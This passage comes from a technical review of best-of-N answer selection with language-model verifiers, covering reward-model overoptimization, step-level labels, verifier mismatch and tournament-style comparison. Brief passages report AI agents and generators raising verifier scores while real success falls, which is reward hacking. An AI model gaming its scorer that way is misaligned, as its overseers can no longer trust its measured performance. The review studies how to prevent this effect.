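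The outcome is worse when the verifier's errors are larger for bad answers. Even normally distributed errors can then make best-of-N less accurate than choosing at random, as in the third row of the table of four cases. In one such simulation, the verifier still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

### Real scores for 10,000 answers per problem

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on the answers that Brown and colleagues released. The data cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Six reward models scored the answers.

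Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the wider spread. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy on most problems would therefore rise at first, then fall once the pool of answers was large enough.

Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the reward models, it rose from 33.5% with 32 samples to 39.5% with 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as declining. An average can therefore mask a sharp decline on some problems, as the overall curve of Lightman and colleagues could.

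Although 71% of cases met the condition, the average did not fall. One reason may be that some crossovers lie beyond 8,192 samples. Another is the shape of the score distributions. On GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same reward model's scores had a mean of 6.4 and a spread of 1.5 for right answers, and a mean of 2.5 and a spread of 2.7 for wrong answers. If the scores were normal, these figures would put the crossover at about 120 samples. But both sets of scores had longer lower tails than upper ones, and much of the wide spread came from wrong answers that scored too low to ever be selected. The condition on spreads is therefore reliable only if the scores are close to normal, and many were not. In one test of fit, which used MATH answers by a weaker generator and one of the reward models, a normal distribution was adequate for the wrong answers' scores on only about 5% of problems.

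The theory was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. At run time, nobody knows which answers are right, so Yano and colleagues fitted two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumed that the one with the higher mean belonged to right answers. They stopped sampling once the lower distribution had the wider spread and the pool had passed the estimated crossover. With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 samples, this raised accuracy on the declining cases from 4.9% to 8.6% and used 28% fewer samples. Accuracy over all cases was almost unchanged, at 39.4%. The rule prevented only a small part of the decline, so the estimated crossover often came too late or not at all.

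### Implicit scaling as a contest between tails

Implicit scaling, the rise in conditional selection accuracy that Zhao and colleagues observed, requires more than a verifier that gives higher scores to answers more likely to be correct. The accept-or-reject verifier in the earlier example does that, yet its conditional accuracy fell from 90% to 67%. On a single problem, conditional accuracy rises only if the highest-scoring correct answer gains on the highest-scoring wrong one as more answers are sampled.

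Zhao and colleagues attributed the rise to differences in quality among right answers. On this account, a few right answers are exceptionally clear, which gives right answers the longer upper tail in the contest. Their choice of questions also fits the second row of the table, where accuracy falls and then rises. They had removed every question on which the majority vote succeeded, so a common wrong answer may often have outscored the typical right one in small pools. This case was rare in Yano and colleagues' data (about 1.4%), but they had not selected for such questions.

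Zhao and colleagues' scores also differ from those in the theory in having a maximum, 50 passed checks out of 50. In a very large pool, several answers will reach that maximum, and accuracy approaches the share of right answers among them.

In the invented example, well-written right solutions made up 2% of samples and scored exactly 0.9, while a very persuasive wrong solution, one sample in 5,000, scored exactly 0.95 and eventually drove accuracy to 0%. Suppose instead that 0.9 and 0.95 are the chances of passing each of 50 independent checks. A well-written right solution then passes all 50 with probability 0.5%, and the persuasive wrong one with probability 7.7%. But the right ones are 100 times as common, so they make up 87% of the answers with a perfect score, and accuracy approaches 87% as more answers are sampled.

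Random variation between checks helps here by giving the many right solutions more chances at a perfect score. More checks per answer would bring the scores closer to 0.9 and 0.95, and in a large enough pool the verifier would again select the persuasive wrong solution.

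## Is it the verifier's size or its training that prevents the decline?

The table compares the verifier that declined in 2021 with the two that kept improving.

| | Cobbe and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Task | GSM8K | MATH | AIME, MATH, LiveBench |
| Labels | Final answer only | Human labels on steps | None |
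| Training solutions | 100 random ones per problem | 75,000, mostly persuasive wrong ones | None |
| Score | Prediction at the last token | Product of step probabilities | Share of 50 checks passed |
| Largest pool | 3,200 | 1,860 | 200 |
| Selection accuracy | Rose to 400, then fell | Rose | Rose |

Every row differs, so comparing the three papers cannot show what prevented the decline. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that larger verifiers and better training both help, and that a large base model is not enough by itself.

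### How the peak moves with verifier size

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of verifier size most directly. The task was to follow general written instructions, which have no answer key, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge, and its scores counted as true quality. The team used the large model's preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then picked the best of n responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator, and the large model scored the pick.

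As n grew, true quality rose and then fell. The gain over an average response, R, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection shifts the responses away from the generator's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. As more samples are drawn, d grows slowly, from 1.9 with 100 samples to 2.4 with 1,000 and 3.2 with 60,000. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the verifier's errors cancel the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

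Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). β decreased smoothly and roughly logarithmically as verifier size increased. Because d grows slowly with n, even a small drop in β moves the peak to a much larger n. The next table starts from a peak at 400 samples, as in the 2021 experiment, and lowers β while keeping α fixed.

| β | Samples at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 400 | – |
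| 10% lower | about 1,300 | 11% higher |
| 20% lower | about 6,700 | 25% higher |
| 50% lower | about 1.3 billion | 100% higher |

By this formula, a verifier with a 20% lower β would still be selecting better answers at 1,860 samples. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula describes an average quality score, not the share of right answers. The formula also predicts that quality eventually declines for any β above zero, so a larger verifier would only postpone the decline.

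Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the verifier's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the verifier may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. They interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger verifiers handle unfamiliar responses better. The generator's size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same number of samples for both.

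### Verifier size on problems with right answers

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suggest that the verifier may often use coarse rules of thumb to tell solutions apart, in which case making it larger would add little. But a larger generator also has higher coverage, so this comparison does not isolate how well the verifier selects. Their standard pool was also only 100 solutions, too few to show the decline.

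Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of selection by keeping Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator and having Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model that costs nearly 20 times less to run, check its answers. The table gives the number of questions solved with 200 answers per question.

| Benchmark (questions) | Coverage | Majority vote | Checked by Flash | Checked by Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 11 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
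| MATH (500) | 495 | 460 | 456 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 164 | 118 | 119 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 137 | 75 | 84 | 97 |

Flash did worse than Pro on all four benchmarks. In total, selecting answers with Pro's checks got 50 more questions right than the majority vote, and selecting with Flash's checks got nine more. On MATH, Flash got four fewer right than the vote, although Zhao and colleagues write in a caption that it matches or exceeds the vote. Flash reduced the cost per question from about $200 to $12.

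This is good evidence that a stronger model selects better from the same generator's answers. It is weaker evidence that size explains the difference, because Flash and Pro may differ in other ways and Pro was checking its own answers. Zhao and colleagues report Flash's results only for 200 answers, so we don't know whether its accuracy would rise or fall as more were sampled.

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven step-level verifiers built on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics improved quickly with size at first, then more slowly. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also found that both outcome and step-level verifiers choose better answers as they get larger, though it reports some declines, which it tentatively attributes to noise in the verifier's scores.

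Increasing a verifier's size may help more in large pools than the diminishing returns in small pools suggest. Chen and colleagues describe baselines that use eight solutions per problem. Dorner and colleagues found that verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters were equally accurate with few samples and differed only with more. Larger models may be better mainly at rejecting the rare, persuasive wrong answers that a pool of eight seldom contains.

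The clearest evidence that size is not enough is that Lightman and colleagues' outcome verifier declined slightly on easy problems. Their step-level verifier had the same GPT-4 base and did not decline, so the difference must come from how the team trained the two verifiers and used them to score solutions.

### More training data

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. For a verifier with 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher true quality and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

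Making a verifier larger and training it on more data might have the same effect. Gao and colleagues trained verifiers with every combination of size and amount of data they tested. They hypothesized that verifiers with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons would perform equally well when used to select answers. They call their results with 1,000 samples weak evidence for this.

In a 2026 follow-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the benefit of a large pool. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let m be the number of training comparisons that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain from selecting the best of N responses is then at most

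σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2m)), where K = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

K is the square of d in the earlier formula. When the pool is small, K is the smaller term, and more samples can raise the gain. Once K passes ln(1 + 2m), the limit depends only on the data. With 100 relevant comparisons, this happens at about 550 samples. With 1,000 comparisons, it happens at about 5,400 samples, but the maximum gain is only 20% higher. This is because, in the model, the comparisons carry no information about responses that do not appear in them. A real verifier can generalize to new responses, so the formula is useful for predicting the trend but not the exact numbers.

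The trend matched experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. Aouad and colleagues trained verifiers with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses. The highest quality reached at any pool size grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. This square root rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The same pattern appeared when the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

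Step-level verifiers need enough data too. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained one on 10,000 task attempts by an AI agent, then trained the agent to earn higher scores from it. The scores kept rising, but the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to the agent drifting away from the behavior in the verifier's training data, and to 10,000 attempts being too few. Training several verifiers on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores kept rising.

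Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that equally accurate verifiers are equally robust. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges reasoned in words first, and others answered directly. On a fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct judges produced better models in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference model. The rating of one model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

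The direct and reasoning judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Training a writer also differs from best-of-N because the writer changes in response to the judge. Size helped here too, with larger direct judges producing better writers even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

### Labeling the verifier's own mistakes

The step labels of Lightman and colleagues form a dataset called PRM800K. The work began with a short phase in which people judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution. This phase produced about 5% of the labels, and much of the labelers' time went on long, repetitive solutions. The team then switched to complete solutions and ran ten rounds of the following procedure:

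1. The generator writes many solutions to each problem.
2. The current verifier ranks them.
3. People label the steps of the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, stopping at the first mistake.
4. The team retrains the verifier on all the labels collected so far.

Labelers knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

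Whether best-of-N succeeds in a large pool depends on the highest-ranked wrong solutions, which a small random sample rarely contains. On Tim's problem, where one solution in 200 was wrong but persuasive, a random sample of ten would include such a solution about 5% of the time. If the verifier instead ranked 1,000 solutions and people labeled the ten highest-ranked wrong ones, about five of those would be persuasive. Retraining could then lower their scores, and the next round would show which wrong solutions now ranked highest.

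In each round, the verifier searched a large pool of solutions, much as it would in the final test. People found its mistakes at the top of the ranking, and the team trained it on them. The 2021 verifier was trained only on random solutions, not on mistakes found this way.

Only 13.2% of the solutions from the ten rounds reached the right answer. An outcome verifier trained on these solutions alone could do well in training by rejecting almost everything. Lightman and colleagues gave this imbalance as their reason for not training theirs that way. Step labels are much more balanced, because wrong solutions usually begin with several correct steps. In the same ten rounds, 74.1% of the labeled steps were correct.

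*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the verifier accepts, while training the verifier to catch them. As the verifier improves, the generator can produce new kinds of errors, so training does not depend on those errors appearing in ordinary samples.

### Separating the labels from the choice of solutions

Human labels were too expensive for Lightman and colleagues to repeat the full experiment with randomly chosen solutions. They ran a cheaper version with small models, whose initial training had used about 200 times less computation than GPT-4's, and replaced the human labelers with the large step-level verifier. This verifier tended to rate steps as correct slightly too often, so the team counted a step as wrong whenever the verifier's estimated probability of an error was above 20%.

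A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each training problem. The team trained small verifiers on exactly the same solutions with three kinds of labels:

- **Step labels:** the large verifier's judgment of each step, up to the first mistake.
- **Outcome labels from the large verifier:** "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- **Outcome labels from the answer key:** "correct" if the final answer matched.

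Each small verifier chose among 500 solutions per test problem. Those trained on step labels did clearly better than those trained on either kind of outcome label, regardless of the number of training solutions. Since the small verifiers differed only in their labels, neither size nor the choice of training solutions can explain the gap. The training solutions were sampled at random, so step labels help even without a search for persuasive wrong solutions to train on.

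Outcome labels from the large verifier worked noticeably better than the other kind, because they don't mark a solution correct when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the step-level verifier's advantage over an ordinary outcome verifier therefore comes from avoiding these mislabeled solutions, and the rest comes from training on where the first mistake is.

The amount of data could also explain why Uesato and colleagues found no difference between the two methods in 2022. Lightman and colleagues suggest that the earlier study had too few step labels for the advantage to show. In the small-scale results, a few solutions with step labels trained a verifier about as well as many with outcome labels.

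To test the choice of solutions, the team trained a simple verifier on one solution to each problem, then had it score 1,000 more for each. For training, they selected a set in which 80% were the highest-scoring wrong solutions and 20% were the highest-scoring remaining solutions, right or wrong. They estimated that this made the step labels 2.6 times as efficient, so 50 selected solutions would be worth about 130 random ones. The gain was slightly smaller than expected when they selected 200 of the 1,000, perhaps because the selected solutions were no longer varied enough.

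These results support the PRM800K method's use of step labels and its focus on persuasive wrong solutions, but not its retraining of the verifier between rounds. When the team retrained the small verifier used for selection as labels came in, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting verifiers were no better. The team still expects some form of retraining to help.

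The evidence is also limited because the large verifier supplied all the step labels, so the small verifiers could have learned to miss the same errors it missed, such as the counting errors. Most of the comparisons also used a fixed pool of 500, so they show that better training raises accuracy at that pool size, but not that it changes the point at which accuracy starts to fall.

The quality of step labels matters as well as their number. Chen and colleagues trained separate verifiers on 400,000 examples from each of three sources: PRM800K, the automatically labelled Math-Shepherd dataset, and a filtered mixture of the two. The filter kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. The verifier trained on the filtered mixture was the most accurate across the pool sizes they tested. Because the three datasets were the same size, the advantage must come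 from more reliable or more varied examples.

### Using a verifier with a different generator

A verifier learns from the mistakes in its training data, and another generator may make different ones. The experiments in the table avoided most of this problem. Lightman and colleagues labeled only solutions from the generator they planned to search, and Zhao and colleagues used one model as both generator and verifier. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tried building the verifier from the generator instead of from the original GPT-3 model. This verifier did slightly better, which they attribute to its familiarity with the generator's style of writing.

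*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) tested verifiers on solutions from generators stronger than those that produced their training data. A step-level verifier trained on solutions by a Mistral model improved the results of the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, but by less than it improved the Mistral model's. Outcome verifiers performed worse than before. In a second test, a step-level verifier trained on DeepSeek's solutions ranked those of OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, one of the best open models for mathematics at the time. It also improved results, but accuracy was not highest with the largest pool, which had 64 solutions. The paper describes this as the stronger generator's solutions exploiting flaws in a weak verifier.

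One cause is how such verifiers get their labels. To avoid paying people to label each step, researchers often have a generator finish a solution several times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The label then depends on the generator's skill as well as on the step. Suppose a solution starts with a clever, correct step from which a weak generator succeeds 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. A verifier trained on the weak generator's results would give that step a low score, even when the strong generator has completed the solution correctly.

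*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns of the opposite error, that step scores can be systematically too high when a verifier guides the search for an answer. It treats uncertainty about the generator separately from uncertainty about the verifier, and it reports that correcting for both improves selection on reasoning tasks that combine text and images.

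Either error harms best-of-N only when it is larger for some solutions than for others and so changes their ranking. In the example above, a wrong solution with familiar steps could outscore the correct solution with the clever first step. Such wrong solutions are more likely to appear in a larger pool.

Other results show that a mismatch need not be serious. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested step-level verifiers on MATH-500 solutions by six generators from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The paper's own method had the highest average accuracy, and it helped with more than one family. But the averages combine pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions, so they could hide a decline in the larger pools.

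Chen and colleagues used the same two verifiers, one trained on mathematics and one on programming, to choose among programs written by three generators. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the mathematics verifier raised accuracy on the BigCodeBench programming tasks from 49.0% to 54.2%. With QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before answering, accuracy was 54.3% without a verifier, 54.2% with the mathematics verifier and 53.1% with the programming verifier. But both verifiers raised QwQ's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 36.1% to 41.9%, so their failure to help on BigCodeBench can't be explained simply by an inability to judge QwQ's programs.

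A verifier can do worse when the subject changes as well as the generator. Khalifa and colleagues' conventional step-level verifier was trained on PRM800K, which contains GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems, but it was then used to rank a Qwen model's solutions to physics problems. Its accuracy fell with only 32 solutions to choose from. The experiment does not show which change contributed more to the decline.

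Self-verification removes the mismatch, but the model may repeat its own misunderstandings when it checks its answers. Comparing Flash with Pro cannot show whether self-verification helps or hurts overall, because Flash is both weaker than Pro and a different model. A fairer test would have a different model as strong as Pro check the same answers.

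## Does comparing candidates with one another keep accuracy rising?

Most of the verifiers discussed so far scored each answer separately. A verifier can also compare answers with one another, and a larger pool gives it more answers to compare.

### What a disagreement reveals

If two solutions to the same problem reach different answers, at least one contains a mistake, and a good place to look for it is where they diverge. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition. How many ways are there to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20? Rotations and reflections count as different arrangements.

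Two sampled solutions to a problem about arranging numbers in a circle both note that 7 can only go between 1 and 2. The first fixes the position of 7, counts 8 ways to place the other numbers, and answers 8. The second allows 7 to take any of the seven positions and answers 7 × 8 = 56, which is correct. A verifier that reads only the first solution finds correct arithmetic on every line, because the error is a missing factor of 7. A verifier that reads both only has to settle whether rotating the circle produces a new arrangement, which the problem statement specifies.

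Zhao and colleagues justify comparing answers by citing earlier research in which language models often missed mistakes but could identify them when given the location. Comparison doesn't help when two solutions contain the same mistake. On the AIME problem about triples, for example, most of the solutions gave the same wrong answer.

### Comparing the highest-scoring answers

In Zhao and colleagues' full procedure, Gemini compares the three highest-scoring answers in pairs when their scores are within 5% of one another and they disagree on the final result. In each comparison, it lists the points where the two solutions diverge and decides which solution is right at each point. It repeats this 100 times per pair, and the procedure returns the answer that wins the most matchups.

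The table shows the number of questions solved with 200 answers per question.

| Benchmark (questions) | Majority vote | Scores only | Scores and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Comparing candidates added 24 correct answers in total, about half of the procedure's lead over the majority vote. On MATH, selecting by score alone did slightly worse than the vote.

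On MATH, the top scores were close together, with the three best answers averaging nearly 90%. At that level, a score based on 50 checks has a standard error of about four points, so a gap of less than five points between two answers could easily be noise. Comparing such answers can separate them, but it adds 300 model calls in these close cases. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether 300 more checks of individual answers would have worked as well.

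This test also used only 200 answers per question, so it does not show how the benefit changes with pool size. Implicit scaling appeared in experiments without the comparison step, so accuracy can rise without it.

### Knockout and all-pairs tournaments

Comparing every answer in the pool requires a rule for combining the results. A *knockout* tournament matches candidates in pairs and eliminates the loser of each match, so 200 candidates need 199 matches. An *all-pairs* tournament matches every candidate with every other and selects the one with the most wins, which takes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 matches for 200 candidates. If each match consists of 100 comparisons, the knockout tournament needs 19,900 comparisons and the all-pairs tournament needs 1.99 million.

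A knockout needs fewer comparisons than an all-pairs tournament, but one loss eliminates an answer. Suppose only one of 200 answers is right and it wins each match 90% of the time. If it has to win eight matches in a row, it survives the knockout only 43% of the time. In an all-pairs tournament, it would win about 179 of its 199 matches and could still finish first despite its losses.

All-pairs tournaments have a different weakness, because they count wins over poor candidates as much as wins over good ones. If we added a persuasive wrong answer that beats 95% of the other wrong ones, it would win about 188 matches and usually finish first, even though it loses to the right answer 90% of the time.

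### A guarantee for knockout tournaments

Guan and Du cite a theorem from *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2025), by Yanxi Chen and colleagues, showing that the failure rate of a knockout tournament can approach zero. The theorem's two main assumptions about a problem are that the generator has a nonzero chance p of producing a right answer, and that the verifier prefers a right answer to a wrong one with a probability q greater than ½.

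If the pool has N answers and each match is decided by a majority of K independent comparisons, the probability of returning a wrong answer is at most

(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(q − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no right answer. The second bounds the chance that the tournament eliminates every right answer when the pool contains at least one. In each round, it is enough to consider one remaining right answer. If it meets another right answer, a right answer advances whichever wins. If it meets a wrong one, the majority favors the wrong answer with probability at most e^(−2K(q − ½)²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. There are at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds (log₂ N rounded up), and adding their risks gives the second term.

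If p is 5%, q is 70%, and each match has 100 comparisons, the failure rate with 200 answers is at most 0.3%. A pool of a million answers would need 20 rounds instead of eight, but about 12 more comparisons per match would keep the second term from growing. If the assumptions hold, accuracy therefore approaches 100% as both the pool and the number of comparisons per match grow.

The guarantee fails if the verifier systematically favors one persuasive wrong answer. Suppose such an answer wins 60% of its comparisons with right answers. Repeated comparisons reinforce this bias, as repeated verdicts on single answers do. A right answer beats the persuasive one in 40% of matches with one comparison, but only about 2% with 100. If one sample in 200 is this wrong answer, as in Tim's problem in the first section, nearly every pool of 1,000 contains it at least once. It will usually win the tournament,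 provided it also beats the other wrong answers.

Such preferences occur in the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from difficult leftover cases, where GPT-4o picked the right answer from a pair only 43.2% of the time and taking the majority of five attempts lowered this to 35.4%. With o1-preview, taking the majority of five raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92%. It would have reached about 97% if o1-preview had been equally reliable on every pair, so o1-preview was probably much less reliable on some pairs than on others. The theorem requires q to be above ½ for every pair of a right and a wrong answer that might be compared, and a good average does not ensure this.

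### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du try to make comparisons more reliable by splitting them up. Five copies of a language model each compare two solutions on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The solution with more votes advances in a knockout tournament. Because language models often favor a solution for its position in the prompt, each copy makes the comparison in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, its vote goes to one of the solutions at random. On the problem about the circle, four of the five copies preferred the right solution, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference.

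The main experiments used eight answers per problem, three generators and five tasks. The aspect-wise tournament did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and task. Two control methods help explain why. One used the same five aspects but approved or rejected each solution by itself. The other used knockout matches decided by five votes on which solution was better overall. The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.2 as the generator and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge. HMMT is a university-run mathematics competition, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of difficult academic questions. The chess task is to complete a legal move.

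| Method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| One solution at a time, five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Pairs, general question | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Pairs, five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

Comparing pairs on a general question did worse on all four tasks than judging single solutions by aspect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator, general comparisons did worse than even the majority vote on these tasks. So comparison helps once the verifier has specific aspects to check, but it is not enough by itself. The improvement from comparing by aspect is statistically clear on every task in the table except HMMT, where it is three problems.

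Guan and Du also tested pools of up to 16 answers. The aspect-wise tournament improved as the pool grew, but so did two methods that don't compare solutions. In several cases, such as GPT-5.2 on the chess task, comparison made accuracy rise faster, so the tournament's lead widened. Comparison also uses up to four times as many input tokens as judging solutions individually, because each verifier reads two solutions at a time, in both orders.

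### Comparison against single judgments for proofs

In one experiment on proofs, scoring candidates separately worked better than either kind of tournament. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts graded all 464 from 0 to 7. The paper's verifier, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem, has it score each proof five times, and takes the median.

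With 16 proofs to choose from, ProofGrader's selections averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible selections. ProofGrader beat the knockout and all-pairs tournaments at every pool size tested, although both tournaments beat a random choice. Scores for some of the comparison-based methods showed signs of declining in the larger pools, so comparing candidates does not guarantee that scores keep rising as the pool grows. However, the all-pairs tournament may still have been improving at 16 proofs.

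Ma and colleagues conclude that good scoring with enough context matters more than repeated comparison. But a new problem has no reference solution, and o3 selected much worse proofs when it scored them without the extra context. In a separate analysis, weak proofs scored an average of 1.7 points higher without this context than with it. Many of the largest differences involved polished proofs with basic logical errors. A reference solution also gives the verifier something to compare a proof with, and unlike another candidate, it is known to be correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence against comparing candidates whose correctness is unknown than against comparison in general.

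*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that neither all-pairs tournaments nor single-proof judgments were clearly better, because the results depended on the model and the dataset. The team tested two models on the 29 problems above and on another 60 with eight proofs each, averaging 32 judgments per proof. With only 29 problems, one problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, which may explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

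The team then combined the two methods to handle larger pools. A knockout tournament reduces the pool to a shortlist, the model judges each shortlisted proof several times, and the proof with the highest average wins. Reducing 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and judging each of those 16 proofs 32 times takes 512 judgments. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 judgments, and comparing every pair would take 32,640 comparisons.

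On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, near the limit of what the generator could solve, the combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did. On problems with numerical answers, the combined method matched or beat comparison alone. The final judgments are useful because a tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong. But they can fail too. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs that all contained critical errors, and taking the majority of five judgments did not fix this.

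### Reading many candidates together

A verifier can also judge the whole pool at once instead of comparing pairs. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this. The network takes as input the generator's internal representation of every final answer, rather than the text of the solutions, and the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then estimates the probability that each candidate's answer is right.

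The generator was a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of processing candidates together, the researchers trained a second network of the same design that processed only one candidate at a time. The table shows results on 448 difficult competition problems from OlympiadBench. It includes an open step-level verifier, which also processes one candidate at a time.

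| Selection method | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Network that sees one candidate | 46.8% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| The same network with a weighted vote | 47.6% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Step-level verifier, 7 billion parameters | 47.4% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Network that sees all candidates | 47.5% | 51.5% | 53.7% |

Between 16 and 64 answers, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with the network that saw one candidate at a time and rose by 2.1 points with the network that saw them all. This is the clearest case in which seeing the other candidates turned a decline into a rise. But a weighted vote using the first network's scores also removed the decline, so much of the difference could come from knowing which answers are common rather than from locating errors. Accuracy also rose with the step-level verifier, which shows that a better verifier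 can avoid the decline without seeing the other candidates.

With 64 answers, the network that saw all candidates also beat the alternatives on the other four benchmarks. On AMC problems it reached 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. The network doesn't depend on an exact count of matching answers. When Kim and colleagues replaced the information about which answers matched with coin flips, in both training and testing, accuracy on the Omni-MATH benchmark fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

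However, they trained a separate network for each pool size. The rise from 16 to 64 is therefore a difference between two networks, whereas the 2021 decline came from using one verifier on larger and larger pools.

### Whether comparison changes the direction of the curve

Pairwise comparisons usually produce a consistent ranking. In Guan and Du's experiments, individual verifiers' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples, meaning that if A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C. If preferences were always transitive and each match had a reliable winner, a tournament would return the candidate at the top of a fixed ranking, which is the same as best-of-N with a different score. As with any score, accuracy could then fall as more candidates are sampled only if a higher rank sometimes meant a lower chance of being right. Comparison prevents a decline if it moves persuasive wrong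 answers down from the top of the ranking.

The number of candidates the verifier compares also matters. In Tim's problem, 30% of solutions are right, and one in 200 is a persuasive wrong solution that outscores all the right ones. Suppose the verifier always prefers a right solution when it compares one directly with a persuasive wrong one. The table shows selection accuracy when the verifier compares no solutions, only the three highest-scoring ones, or the whole pool in a tournament.

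| Samples (N) | Highest score | Top three compared | All compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| 100 | 61% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 12% | over 99.9% |

Comparing the top three candidates helps a great deal with 100 samples, but it only delays the decline in accuracy. A pool of 1,000 contains about five persuasive wrong solutions, which usually fill all three places and leave no correct solution to compare them with. If those three share a final answer, the rule used by Zhao and colleagues would not start a comparison. A tournament over the whole pool avoids this problem, but only because the example assumes that direct comparison reveals the error. If the verifier still preferred the persuasive wrong solution, accuracy would fall just as it does without comparison.

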